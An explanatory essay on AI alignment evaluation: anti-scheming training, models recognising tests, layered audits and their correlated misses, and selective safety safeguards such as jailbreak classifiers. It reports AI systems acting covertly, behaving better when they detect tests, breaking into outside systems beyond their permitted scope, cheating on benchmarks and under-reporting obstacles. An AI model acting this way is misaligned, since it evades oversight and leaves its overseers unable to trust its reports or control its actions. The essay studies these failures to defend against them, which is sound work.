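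*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) partly explains why some prompts bring the bad behaviour back. The strongest ones put the model in an internal state close to the one the inoculation prompt produced, and this similarity predicts a prompt's strength better than similarity of wording does. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes inoculation as moving the triggers for bad behaviour outside normal use. On this view, the behaviour is still in the model, and the fix works as long as nobody uses a prompt close to the trigger.

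These experiments may exaggerate the problem for real products. Most of them trained a model to imitate text written by another model, whereas in reinforcement learning a model learns from its own attempts. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on its own answers, harmless prompts no longer triggered misbehaviour, and with the exact inoculation prompt the model gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time instead of 21.6%. They also found that the fixes often reduced misbehaviour even when a trigger was present. Anthropic has used inoculation in its production training, which seems sensible on this evidence, provided that nobody treats a clean result on standard questions as proof that the misbehaviour is gone.

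Removing 99% of the bad examples from training data may remove far less than 99% of the bad behaviour. Khalifa and Khan (2026) found in *Countdown-Code* that a model can learn reward hacking when as little as 1% of the examples it imitates contain it, and that later reinforcement learning amplifies the behaviour.

### Training against covert actions

OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, tried a more direct approach in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025). Scheming means an AI system secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. It is hard to observe, so the researchers instead measured covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly in a test.

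The researchers trained o3 and o4-mini, two OpenAI models that reason in writing before they act. They used deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to recall a written set of principles and reason about them first. The principles told the models not to act covertly or deceive people strategically, and to be open about their reasoning. The researchers then tested the models in more than 180 environments, grouped into 26 evaluations that differed widely from the training.

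| | Covert actions before | Covert actions after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 13% | 0.4% | 97% |
| o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% | 97% |

That roughly thirtyfold fall is impressive because it appeared in situations the training had not covered. The training also largely stopped models from pursuing a hidden goal that the researchers had planted in them. But a few serious cases remained, and further attempts to provoke misbehaviour uncovered more.

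The models also often mentioned in their reasoning that they might be in a test. They took fewer covert actions when the researchers made them treat the situation as a test, and more when the researchers made them treat it as real. Some of the thirtyfold reduction may therefore come from models recognising that they are being tested.

A simple formula shows how much this could matter. Let *a* be the share of tests that the model recognises, *s* its rate of covert action in those tests, and *q* its rate when it takes the situation to be real. The measured rate is then

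m = a × s + (1 − a) × q

Suppose the model never acts covertly when it recognises a test, so s is zero. The real rate is then m/(1 − a). If the model recognises half the tests both before and after training, both real rates are twice the measured ones, and the 97% reduction still holds. But if it recognised no tests before training and 90% of them afterwards, the real rate fell only from 13% to 4%, a reduction of 69%. A change in how often the model recognises tests therefore distorts the comparison, and the researchers could not rule out that such a change explained part of their result.

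### What a 97% reduction is worth

Suppose that agents based on one model carry out 10 million tasks a day, and that one task in 1,000 is as likely to lead to covert action as the tests were. Those 10,000 tasks would lead to 1,300 covert actions a day at o3's original rate, and 40 at the new rate.

If each covert action does minor, repairable damage, the training has removed 97% of the harm with modest downsides and is as worthwhile as the seat belt. Suppose instead that one covert action in 100,000 leads to an irreversible disaster.

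| | Rate per temptation | Covert actions per day | Chance of disaster within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 13% | 1,300 | 99% |
| After training, if tests match use | 0.4% | 40 | 14% |
| After training, if the model recognised 90% of tests | 4% | 400 | 77% |

Even if the tests perfectly reflect how the model behaves in use, the chance of disaster within five years is about 52%. The training still adds a lot of time before a disaster is likely, as removing causes A and B did in the five-cause example. But if the model had learned to recognise tests, most of that extra time would disappear without changing the test results.

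The rate of covert action would have to be about 1 in 3,650 temptations to bring the yearly chance of disaster down to 1%. By a standard rule of thumb, *n* tests without a failure show with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below 3/n, so about 11,000 clean tests would be enough. A large developer can run that many, but it is hard to make them realistic and to include the situations in which the model would fail.

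Anthropic's assessment of four incidents from 2026 shows what can happen when training misses a situation. Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. They had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. The company later scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. The four severe incidents involved only seven runs, or about one transcript in 69 million.

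But when Anthropic rebuilt a similar exercise as a simulation, with no solution inside the permitted scope, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The company's pre-release tests had not revealed misalignment this severe. They had never included a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was real or simulated. Thousands more tests of the usual kinds, like another basement generator at Fukushima Daiichi, would not have helped, because they would have had the same gap.

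Two newer Claude models took such actions about 30% of the time in the rebuilt exercise, which looks like a substantial improvement. They did so only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the result to the real world. The company also considers the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling the model to carry out a cyberattack and released products have further safeguards.

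### Tests that models recognise

Awareness of being tested has become more common in AI models since the o3 experiments. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes it in both open and proprietary models, and mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment of one leading model because the model so often referred to being tested.

The problem is sharper in the newest models. OpenAI calls GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, its most aligned model so far. The model was more likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to respect security restrictions and stay within its authorised scope, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, but its written reasoning had become harder to monitor. Apollo Research tested it and concluded that, because of its awareness of tests, low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment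 or misalignment", as the newsletter Transformer reported. A few days after the release, OpenAI added a note to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

None of this requires deliberate deception by the model. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a model that picked up quirks of its tests by accident from one that behaves well in tests to serve some other aim, and argues that the two can't be told apart by their behaviour in the tests. Any regular difference between tests and use, such as unusually tidy test prompts, can be enough to make a model behave differently in each, even if it can't identify a test with certainty.

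A training fix can shift the remaining danger even if nothing is trying to get round the fix. Developers keep changes that improve test results, but some of these may improve the model's behaviour only in tests rather than everywhere. Choosing changes this way moves misbehaviour towards situations that nobody is measuring. Attackers have a similar effect when they deliberately look for accounts without multi-factor authentication.

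### Automated researchers and ten known failures

Fixes are becoming easier to develop for misbehaviour that people can already measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten known problems, including deception, reward hacking and flattering agreement with a user's mistakes. For each problem, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, wrote training methods, tested them on small open models and built on one another's results.

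The researchers scored a method by how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score it closed on each of three to five benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). They then combined the results with a geometric mean, which multiplies them together and takes a root. If a method closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third, an ordinary average gives it 60%, while the geometric mean gives it zero. As in a weakest-link system, an agent can't succeed by fixing only the easy parts.

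The best methods worked on all ten problems. They also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen and kept working on models up to 4.7 times as large. According to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap for deception, compared with 20% for human researchers. The comparison favoured the agents, because the 28 human researchers had up to eight hours and could not revise their ideas after a trial, whereas the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and the human researchers were paid $150 an hour.

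Chen and colleagues checked 1,601 records of the agents' work on fixing reward hacking and excluded the 2.4% in which the agents had themselves cheated. Some agents had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, and others had built training data that imitated the benchmarks. They also found that training against only one benchmark gave no general improvement, which is further evidence that a fix tends to generalise only as broadly as the range of situations used to train it.

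All ten problems already had good benchmarks, as the study's title implies. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay written by an Anthropic researcher and first circulated inside the company, argues that the same is true of almost everything the field has fixed so far. Its author thinks current models are fairly well aligned and counts inoculation prompting as real progress. But the misaligned models found so far were easy to catch, because they wrote their bad intentions into their reasoning and misbehaved in invented scenarios. A more capable model might do neither, and developers could not then tell whether a fix had worked.

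This objection matters less if the failures that have benchmarks resemble those that don't. Success on unseen benchmarks suggests that some fixes carry over to related problems. But new kinds of failure keep turning up. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) described four more in leading models, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud. Automated repair shortens the time between finding a failure and fixing it, but someone has to find it first, for instance through audits that look for misalignment after training.

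### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, an update planned for October, because the model had not met the company's standards for safety and alignment. In internal tests, the model showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor and sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). It also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking first.

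The failure seems to have been linked to an improvement. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, GPT-6.1 Astra was less prone to stopping before a task was finished, which OpenAI calls "model laziness", but more willing to continue without permission, sometimes using outside tools when that could be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles. Training against one fault can therefore strengthen another, and a developer who measured only unfinished work would have seen the improvement but missed the new risk.

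The tests worked in this case. Models tend to behave better when they recognise a test, so a model that deceives its testers probably deceives users at least as often. A bad result is therefore much stronger evidence than a good one, and internal tests can be a useful reason to hold a model back even if passing them is a poor reason to trust it.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, nearly two months later. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI had also paused training of its most capable systems after a series of security incidents, and resumed only after cutting off their internet access. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its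 work. The new model also showed more signs of recognising tests, so its scores are weaker evidence of alignment than GPT-6 Astra's were.

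## A proposal to catch misaligned AI with several imperfect checks

If passing one kind of test is weak evidence that a model is aligned, passing several very different kinds should be stronger evidence. *Putting up Bumpers*, a 2025 essay on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog, proposes a safety strategy based on this idea. The title refers to the barriers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutters, so even a badly aimed ball hits some pins. Similarly, a developer who can't reliably train an aligned model may still be able to notice a misaligned one and try again.

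The essay is about early AGI (artificial general intelligence), which it defines as systems about as capable as human experts in at least some important fields. AI companies may soon rely on such systems for much of their research, including research on safety. A misaligned system could then sabotage the work meant to make its successors safe.

### Train, audit, go back

Under the plan, a developer starts with a model that has only learned from text and uses existing methods to train it to be helpful, harmless and honest. At several points the developer runs an alignment audit, a systematic search for signs that the model has aims nobody intended. The audit uses many methods in parallel. Some are interpretability methods, which examine the model's internal activity, while others try to provoke bad behaviour or prompt the model outside the usual chat format.

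If an audit finds a warning sign, the developer looks for the cause, perhaps by reading the training tasks or testing earlier versions of the model. The developer then goes back as far in training as necessary, changes the training and tries again. Once the audits find no more warning signs, the developer releases the model but keeps monitoring it. A serious warning sign after release restarts the search for a cause. If attempts keep failing in the same way, the developer should change plans and explain as well as possible why alignment looks so hard.

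Anthropic had already done this on a small scale. It found reward hacking on coding tasks when it tested partly trained versions of Claude 3.7, and it reduced the problem by changing the training. The author admits that the released model still took shortcuts, which could make it frustrating to code with.

The plan assumes that the warning signs will stop after a fairly small number of attempts, and that a model which no longer shows any is very likely to be aligned. The author isn't certain of either assumption, but gives several reasons to take them seriously. Existing training methods seem able to produce an aligned model under good conditions, though they can also fail. Nobody is likely to understand alignment well enough in the short term to predict which attempts will succeed, so developers will have to rely on trial and error. And if a model is misaligned enough to cause irreversible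 harm, some known technique could probably reveal this in time.

The author thinks no single check is reliable enough, but about half a dozen together should catch any potentially catastrophic misalignment in an early AGI system if the developer puts serious effort into each. To avoid detection, a model with harmful goals would have to keep any hint of them out of both its internal activity and its written reasoning, even while researchers manipulated its inputs and internal state. It would also have to distinguish real opportunities to cause harm from many artificial ones while people regularly spot-checked its work.

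The author acknowledges the plan's limits. A developer who adopts it largely gives up on arguing confidently from principle that a model is safe. Warning signs will often be ambiguous, because behavioural tests can't cleanly separate mistakes from deliberate misconduct. Each new attempt may also mean throwing away much of an expensive training run. The author expects the plan's main assumptions to start failing for systems far above human level.

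### How much six checks can catch

Suppose that each of six checks misses 30% of misaligned models. If the checks fail independently, the chance that a misaligned model gets past all six is

0.3⁶ ≈ 0.0007, or about 0.07%

Now suppose that 5% of misaligned models can get past every check, perhaps because all the checks rely on the same mistaken assumption, and that the checks fail independently on the other 95%. If each check still misses 30% overall, it must miss about 26.3% of those others. The chance of getting past all six is then

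0.05 + 0.95 × 0.263⁶ ≈ 0.0503, or about 5%

This is almost 70 times as high, but a developer who tested the checks one at a time would see no difference, because each check misses 30% of misaligned models in both cases. To detect the difference, the developer has to run all the checks on the same models and count how many models get past all of them.

| Checks | Missed by all, independent failures | Missed by all, 5% defeat every check |
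|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 11.6% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 6.7% |
| 6 | 0.07% | 5.03% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 5.00% |

When checks share failures, the first three provide most of the benefit, and going from six to ten barely lowers the joint miss rate. The beta-factor model gave the same result for backup generators. A seventh check that caught half of the difficult 5% and no other models would cut the joint miss rate to about 2.5%. It would look useless on its own because it would miss 97.5% of misaligned models.

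Experience with software gives some reason to expect shared failures. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which people independently wrote programs to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the hard parts. AI models have the same problem. In a test of twelve models on 224 programming problems, programs from different models often failed the same tests. A majority vote among five of them gave less than half the gain in reliability that it would have given if their failures had been independent.

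The same paper cites evidence that models' errors become more alike as models become more capable, and that a model acting as a judge favours models similar to itself. This matters for the bumpers plan because AI models now do part of the auditing, and an auditor that resembles the model it audits may have the same blind spots.

But these experiments probably overstate the problem for a well-designed set of checks, because the programs all did the same job from the same specification. Watching a model's behaviour and examining its internal activity produce different kinds of evidence. Voting helped somewhat even with five similar programs.

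### Seven techniques and their shared weaknesses

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, examined how much the failure conditions of different AI safety techniques overlap. They chose seven techniques and seven conditions that might defeat them, and judged each combination based on how the technique works and on earlier research. They ran no experiments and describe the analysis as exploratory.

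Three of the techniques train a language model on feedback. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, another AI system rates them. In weak-to-strong generalisation, a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. Representation engineering finds the activity inside a model that corresponds to a concept such as honesty, and strengthens or weakens it. Scientist AI is a proposed system that would explain and predict things without pursuing goals of its own. In iterated amplification, a person breaks a hard task into easier ones for weaker AI systems, and the combined result trains a stronger system.

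One of the seven conditions concerns the safety tax, which is the added expense and any loss of performance from making an AI system safe. A technique gives no protection if its safety tax is so high that developers refuse to use it.

| Condition | Three feedback techniques | Debate | Representation engineering | Scientist AI | Iterated amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers won't pay a safety tax | holds | unclear | holds | may fail | may fail |
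| AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | may fail | may fail | holds | may fail | holds |
| Models learn early to pretend to be aligned | may fail | holds | may fail | holds | unclear |
| AI systems collude | may fail, except human feedback | may fail | holds | unclear | unclear |
| Emergent misalignment | may fail | may fail | holds | holds | holds |
| Judging work is hardly easier than doing it | may fail | may fail | holds | holds | holds |
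| Good behaviour in training carries over badly | may fail | may fail | may fail | holds | may fail |

The three feedback techniques are cheap and easy to add to current training, but they share five of the seven weaknesses. A developer who used all three would therefore get much less protection than three techniques with separate weaknesses would provide. If each shared weakness had an independent 1% chance of arising, and any one defeated all three techniques, the chance of all three failing together would be 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%. Improving the techniques against other problems would not lower that figure.

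Dung and Mai conclude that relying only on feedback techniques is highly risky. They want researchers to prioritize techniques that fail under different conditions, even if those techniques fail more often. For the same reason, a poor backup of a different kind was worth more than a third good generator. They also suggest keeping some techniques in reserve in case conditions change, and being more cautious about releasing powerful systems if the available safeguards turn out to be highly correlated.

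Debate and representation engineering are the most promising pair in Dung and Mai's comparison. Of the conditions they examined, only poor generalization from training clearly threatens both. But nobody has shown that debate works in a leading AI system, or that the two can be combined. Scientist AI and iterated amplification avoid most of the weaknesses of the feedback techniques, but they have a much higher safety tax. Dung and Mai therefore think publicly funded projects may be better placed to develop them than companies in a race.

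The table shows where to look for shared failures, but it doesn't measure how large they are. Two techniques that share one weakness that matters all the time may fail together more often than two that share five weaknesses that almost never matter. Dung and Mai also left out audits and monitoring, which make up most of the bumpers plan, though they consider both promising additions because these methods work so differently from training. That difference helps less against a model that pretends to be aligned, since it could mislead both the people training it and the people testing its behaviour.

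### Retraining until a model passes

The loop of auditing and retraining selects for models that pass the checks. A developer who keeps retraining until a model passes will eventually get one that does, but it may be a misaligned model that the checks missed.

Suppose that aligned models always pass and misaligned ones pass 1% of the time. If half of 10,000 training attempts are misaligned, 5,000 aligned models pass and so do 50 misaligned ones. A model that passes is therefore misaligned about 1% of the time. If 99% of the attempts are misaligned, 100 aligned models pass along with 99 misaligned ones, so a model that passes is misaligned about half the time. In general, if a share b of attempts is misaligned and the checks miss a share m of those, the chance that a model which passes is misaligned is

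(b × m) ÷ (b × m + 1 − b)

The next table applies this to the miss rates in the six-check example as well.

| Share of attempts misaligned | Checks miss 0.07% | Checks miss 1% | Checks miss 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 0.07% | 1% | 5% |
| 90% | 0.7% | 8% | 31% |
| 99% | 7% | 50% | 83% |

A developer won't know which row applies, but can use the number of failed attempts to judge which is more likely. With a 1% miss rate, getting a model that passes takes about two attempts on average if half of the models are misaligned, and about fifty if 99% are. Suppose the developer thinks at first that there is a 1% chance the 99% figure is right, and that otherwise the 50% figure is. After ten failures, the developer should give the 99% figure about a 90% chance. If the next model passed, it would have about a 14% chance of being misaligned, compared with 1% for a model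 that passed on the first attempt.

This calculation assumes that the developer learns nothing from the failures. Under the plan, developers should look for the causes so that later attempts are more likely to be aligned. If that works, a long series of failures is less alarming.

But retraining can also make the checks less reliable. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, warns that using a monitor's verdicts as a training signal could lead an AI system to hide bad behaviour instead of giving it up. If changes to the training raised the pass rate of misaligned models from 1% to 10%, then 9% of the models that passed would be misaligned, even if only half the training attempts produced misaligned models. *Putting up Bumpers* also recognises this danger, and says developers should treat the cause of a warning sign rather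 than mask its first symptoms.

The author estimates that a developer with excellent versions of all the proposed checks could plausibly repeat the loop thousands of times without weakening them much, but that with only two or three checks and some bad luck, a handful of attempts could be too many. The author also suggests introducing new checks late in the process. A new check is more useful than one used in earlier attempts because nobody has yet adjusted the training to satisfy it.

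Outsiders can't easily tell whether selection pressure is at work. OpenAI's replacement for GPT-6.1 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests, which could be because it was selected for passing them or because models in general have become more aware of tests.

Real checks also raise false alarms. If each of six independent checks wrongly flags 5% of aligned models, about 26% of aligned models will set off at least one. False alarms hardly change the figures in the table, but they make the plan more expensive and give a hurried developer a plausible excuse to ignore a warning.

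### Layered safeguards in current practice

Leading developers now describe much of their safety work as defence in depth. Dung and Mai note that OpenAI lists it among its core safety principles. For misalignment, Shah and colleagues propose two lines of defence. The first is to train an aligned model. The second is to limit the damage if that training fails, by monitoring the model and restricting its access to systems, as a company might with an employee it doesn't trust.

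These restrictions are a useful addition to the bumpers plan because they don't require anyone to recognise that a model is misaligned. A model without access to a power station's controls can't misuse them, regardless of its audit results.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment with an advisory panel from more than 30 countries and international organisations, also supports layering safeguards. It compares this to using vaccines, masks and hand-washing against infectious disease. A typical AI product might combine a safety-trained model with filters on what users ask and what the model answers, plus further monitoring. Such systems are becoming more common. In tests reported by developers, prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, also succeeds less often than it used to, though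 still at a relatively high rate.

Most of those tests measure protection against people who attack or misuse AI systems. A filter that blocks instructions for making a weapon may do nothing about a model that quietly weakens its developer's safety code. Bengio and colleagues also find little evidence on how well safeguards work across the many ways people use AI. They add that defence in depth may do less against systemic risks, which come from the widespread use of AI across society. Interpretability, one of the most distinctive checks in the bumpers plan, has rarely been used in commercial systems, and nobody has shown that it can compete with other ways of evaluating a model.

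A developer can also make its checks more independent by changing who runs them. Shah and colleagues recommend separating the people who attack safeguards from the people who build them, to reduce shared blind spots. Government testing separates these roles further. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes how the UK's AI Security Institute tested whether four models tended to sabotage safety research, using simulations in which each model worked as a research assistant inside an AI company. The institute also examined whether the models could distinguish these tests from real use.

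### Audits of planted misalignment

Researchers can measure an audit's miss rate only if they know which models are misaligned. They therefore train models to misbehave and ask others to find out how. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes an early exercise in which Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and had teams who didn't know the objective investigate it. *Putting up Bumpers* takes the results as evidence that several independent methods can reveal things ordinary behavioural tests miss, at least under favourable conditions. Anthropic researchers later built an AI agent that could do such audits by itself. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that it found 7 of 10 planted behaviours.

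The largest test so far, *AuditBench*, had less encouraging results. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country. They also trained the models not to admit to the behaviour when asked. An investigator agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

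With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best added tool, which had a second model write varied prompts for the target, raised this to 58.0%. Most of the improvement came from models that were fairly easy to audit, and there was little improvement for the hardest group. Some tools that helped with easy models made the agent worse on hard ones. Tools also often produced useful evidence that the agent didn't use or understand, so a developer can't judge a check by the quality of its evidence alone.

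If six independent checks each missed 42% of models, as the best tool does, they would jointly miss only about 0.5% (0.42⁶). But some behaviours are much harder to find than others, and this alone can make the checks miss the same models. In 64 runs on each behaviour, the agent using ordinary chat found one related to animal welfare 60 times, but found a tendency to defer to users only 17 times. If six checks each had this record, and models were split equally between the two behaviours, each check would miss about 40% of models on average. Treating the checks as independent would give a joint miss rate of 0.4%, but they would actually miss about 8%, nearly all of them models that defer to users.

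When the agent also had summaries from Petri, a program that holds long test conversations with a model, it did slightly worse overall, succeeding in 30.9% of runs. But it found the deferential models 41 times out of 64 and the animal-welfare ones 37 times. If runs fail independently for each behaviour, two runs with ordinary chat would both miss about 27% of models in the same mixed group, while one run with ordinary chat and one with Petri would both miss only about 15%. Sheshadri and colleagues singled out these two behaviours because the tools differed so much on them, so the usual benefit is probably smaller. Still, the example shows that a check with a lower average success rate can be the better one to add.

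*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a test closer to the danger the bumpers plan is meant to prevent. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage the company, and did not flag two harmless ones. However, the saboteurs had not been trained to hide, and catching three out of three is statistically compatible with a miss rate as high as 63%.

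More planted models would give a better estimate, but the very low miss rates claimed for layered checks are hard to confirm. By the rule of thumb for tests without failures, a developer would have to catch all of about 60 planted models to show that the joint miss rate is below 5%. Showing that it is below 0.07% would take more than 4,000 without a miss. The planted models would also have to resemble the misaligned ones that training might produce by accident, and nobody knows what those would be like.

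The bumpers plan includes a harder test. A red team that knows all the checks tries to build a misaligned model that can pass them and then take a harmful action in a simulation. If the team succeeds, the checks need work. If it fails, *Putting up Bumpers* counts that only as indirect evidence of safety, because the range of possible misaligned models is so large.

### Misalignment that nobody planted

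*Putting up Bumpers* said in 2025 that there had been essentially no natural case of misalignment that thorough testing before release clearly could not have caught. The break-ins by Claude models during cybersecurity exercises in 2026 don't contradict this, because a suitable simulation did reveal the behaviour. But Anthropic built that simulation only after the break-ins. Testing can catch a problem before release only if someone thinks of the right situation to test.

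Anthropic's published risk assessments rely partly on its audits. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that misaligned actions by the company's models would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed a later sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 and disagreed mainly about how well the alignment assessment could detect misalignment. METR thought the model's awareness of tests might have weakened the results. It also knew of some minor misaligned behaviour that the assessment had missed, and suspected there was more.

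METR's finding shows that real audits miss things and that outside reviewers can find some of them. It doesn't give a miss rate for dangerous misalignment, because minor misbehaviour may be harder to spot than a serious plan for sabotage, or less of a priority.

Redwood Research, an organisation that studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are misaligned, has criticised the assessments carried out by Anthropic and other developers. It thinks weak assessments aren't a critical problem yet, because models at the level of Claude Mythos seem unlikely to cause a catastrophe whether or not anyone audits them. This resembles the top row of the retraining table, where dangerous models are rare and even checks that miss 5% of them leave little risk. Redwood expects that later models may be misaligned more often, better at avoiding detection and capable of far more damage. Developers would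 then depend on the checks to prevent a catastrophe, and Redwood is unsure whether current methods could reliably catch a misaligned leading model a year from now.

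## Reserving costly safeguards for the riskiest AI tasks

Running several checks on everything an AI system does is expensive, and a developer who pays for them may lose customers to a competitor who doesn't. In *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?* (June 2026), the researcher Ozzie Gooen considers spreading this cost, or "safety tax", unevenly across tasks. He thinks developers could get much or most of the available safety benefit by using expensive, highly vetted systems for the fewer than 1% of tasks that could lead to a catastrophe, and ordinary systems for the rest.

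For the riskiest tasks, a developer could use far more computing power to check an agent's steps as it works, or give the task to a different model built for transparency and reliability. Gooen suggests reserving some decisions in AI development for a small set of vetted agents, perhaps approved by a government. He also expects a market for such agents, because customers would probably use them for some of their most important work even at a hundred times the usual price.

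### The cost of a selective safeguard

Suppose that an ordinary task costs 1 unit, and that a share f of tasks gets a treatment that costs k times as much. The average cost of a task is then

(1 − f) × 1 + f × k = 1 + f(k − 1)

If safeguards make 0.1% of tasks cost a hundred times as much, the total cost is 1 + 0.001 × 99 = 1.099 times the original, an increase of about 10%.

| Share of tasks treated | Added cost at 10 times the price | Added cost at 100 times the price |
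|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 9.9% |
| 1% | 9% | 99% |
| 5% | 45% | 495% |

"Under 1%" of tasks can therefore raise total spending modestly or nearly double it. The formula also assumes all tasks are the same size, but the riskiest ones are probably longer than average, because an agent may work on them for hours. If each uses 20 times as much computing power as an ordinary task, then 0.1% of tasks account for about 2% of spending, and spending a hundred times as much on them raises the total by about 194%.

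This spending buys much safety only if risk is concentrated in a few tasks. For 0.1% of tasks to carry 90% of the risk, the average task in that group must be about 9,000 times as risky as the average task outside it. That is quite possible, since an agent that suggests a recipe can hardly cause a catastrophe, while one that helps train the next leading model conceivably could.

Someone must also be able to recognise the risky tasks in advance. Gooen thinks some places to start are fairly obvious, such as developing leading AI models and migrating a major company's database. He also suggests redesigning work so that the dangerous part is small. Companies already do this with money by giving a few trusted employees access to the bank account and requiring everyone else to send them requests.

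### When the screen makes mistakes

Suppose that one task in 1,000 is risky, and that an automatic screen decides which tasks get the hundredfold treatment. The screen finds 80% of the risky tasks and wrongly flags 1% of the others. The share of tasks it flags is

0.8 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999 ≈ 0.0108

The added cost is 0.0108 × 99, or about 107%, compared with about 10% for a perfect screen. More than 12 of every 13 flagged tasks are harmless, and the screen misses a fifth of the risky tasks, which get no protection.

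| Harmless tasks wrongly flagged | Added cost |
|---|---|
| None | 8% |
| 0.01% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 18% |
| 1% | 107% |
| 5% | 502% |

False alarms matter so much because harmless tasks outnumber risky ones by 999 to 1. If the screen finds 80% of the risky tasks, it can wrongly flag only about one harmless task in 5,000 before the added cost exceeds 10%.

Missed tasks reduce the benefit. If the risky tasks carry 90% of the danger, the screen finds 80% of them, and the expensive treatment prevents 95% of the harm in those it finds, then the share of the total danger removed is

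0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95 ≈ 68%

A second, cheaper check can remove most of the added cost. Suppose that every flagged task first goes through a check that costs as much as doing two ordinary tasks, and that this check clears 98% of the false alarms without clearing any risky task. The check adds about 2% to the total cost and the hundredfold treatment adds about 10%, so together they add 12% instead of 107%. But the second check can't catch a risky task that the first screen missed. The first screen should therefore flag tasks liberally, and the second check should be accurate enough to clear false alarms without clearing risky tasks.

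Misses are also hard to notice, because nobody looks closely at unflagged tasks. In this example, about one unflagged task in 5,000 is risky. A developer who runs 10 million tasks a day could give the expensive treatment to 5,000 unflagged tasks chosen at random. This would add about 5% to the bill and find roughly one missed task a day. Within a few months, the developer would have a fair estimate of the miss rate, provided that the people or systems checking the tasks can recognize risky ones.

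### Anthropic's classifiers for chemical and biological misuse

Anthropic uses a screen of this kind to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Its models already refuse such requests, but a carefully written prompt, called a jailbreak, can sometimes get an answer anyway. The greatest worry is a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on most questions in a subject, because an amateur would need reliable answers to many questions to build such a weapon.

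In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues trained two classifiers, models that label text as harmful or harmless, to check users' requests and the AI's answers respectively. The training examples came from a written list of permitted and forbidden subjects, so developers could change what the classifiers blocked by editing the list. On 10,000 artificial jailbreak attempts, the classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%.

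This first version checked everything, so it wasn't selective in Gooen's sense. It used 23.7% more compute and raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, a rise that was not statistically significant. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) also reports a public trial in which 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to break the system. It held for five days, but by the end of the week four participants had obtained answers to all eight test questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

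The successor, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), is a true two-stage system. The first stage examines internal activity as the model writes. The model produces this activity anyway, so the screening adds almost no computation. Suspicious exchanges go to a separate classifier, which reads the question and answer together. The system then combines the two scores to decide whether to refuse.

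| | First version (2025) | Successor (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic that gets the costlier check | all | about 5.5% |
| Added computing cost | 23.7% | about 1% |
| Refusals on ordinary traffic | up by 0.38 points | 0.05% |
| Time spent trying to break it | about 3,700 hours | about 1,700 hours |
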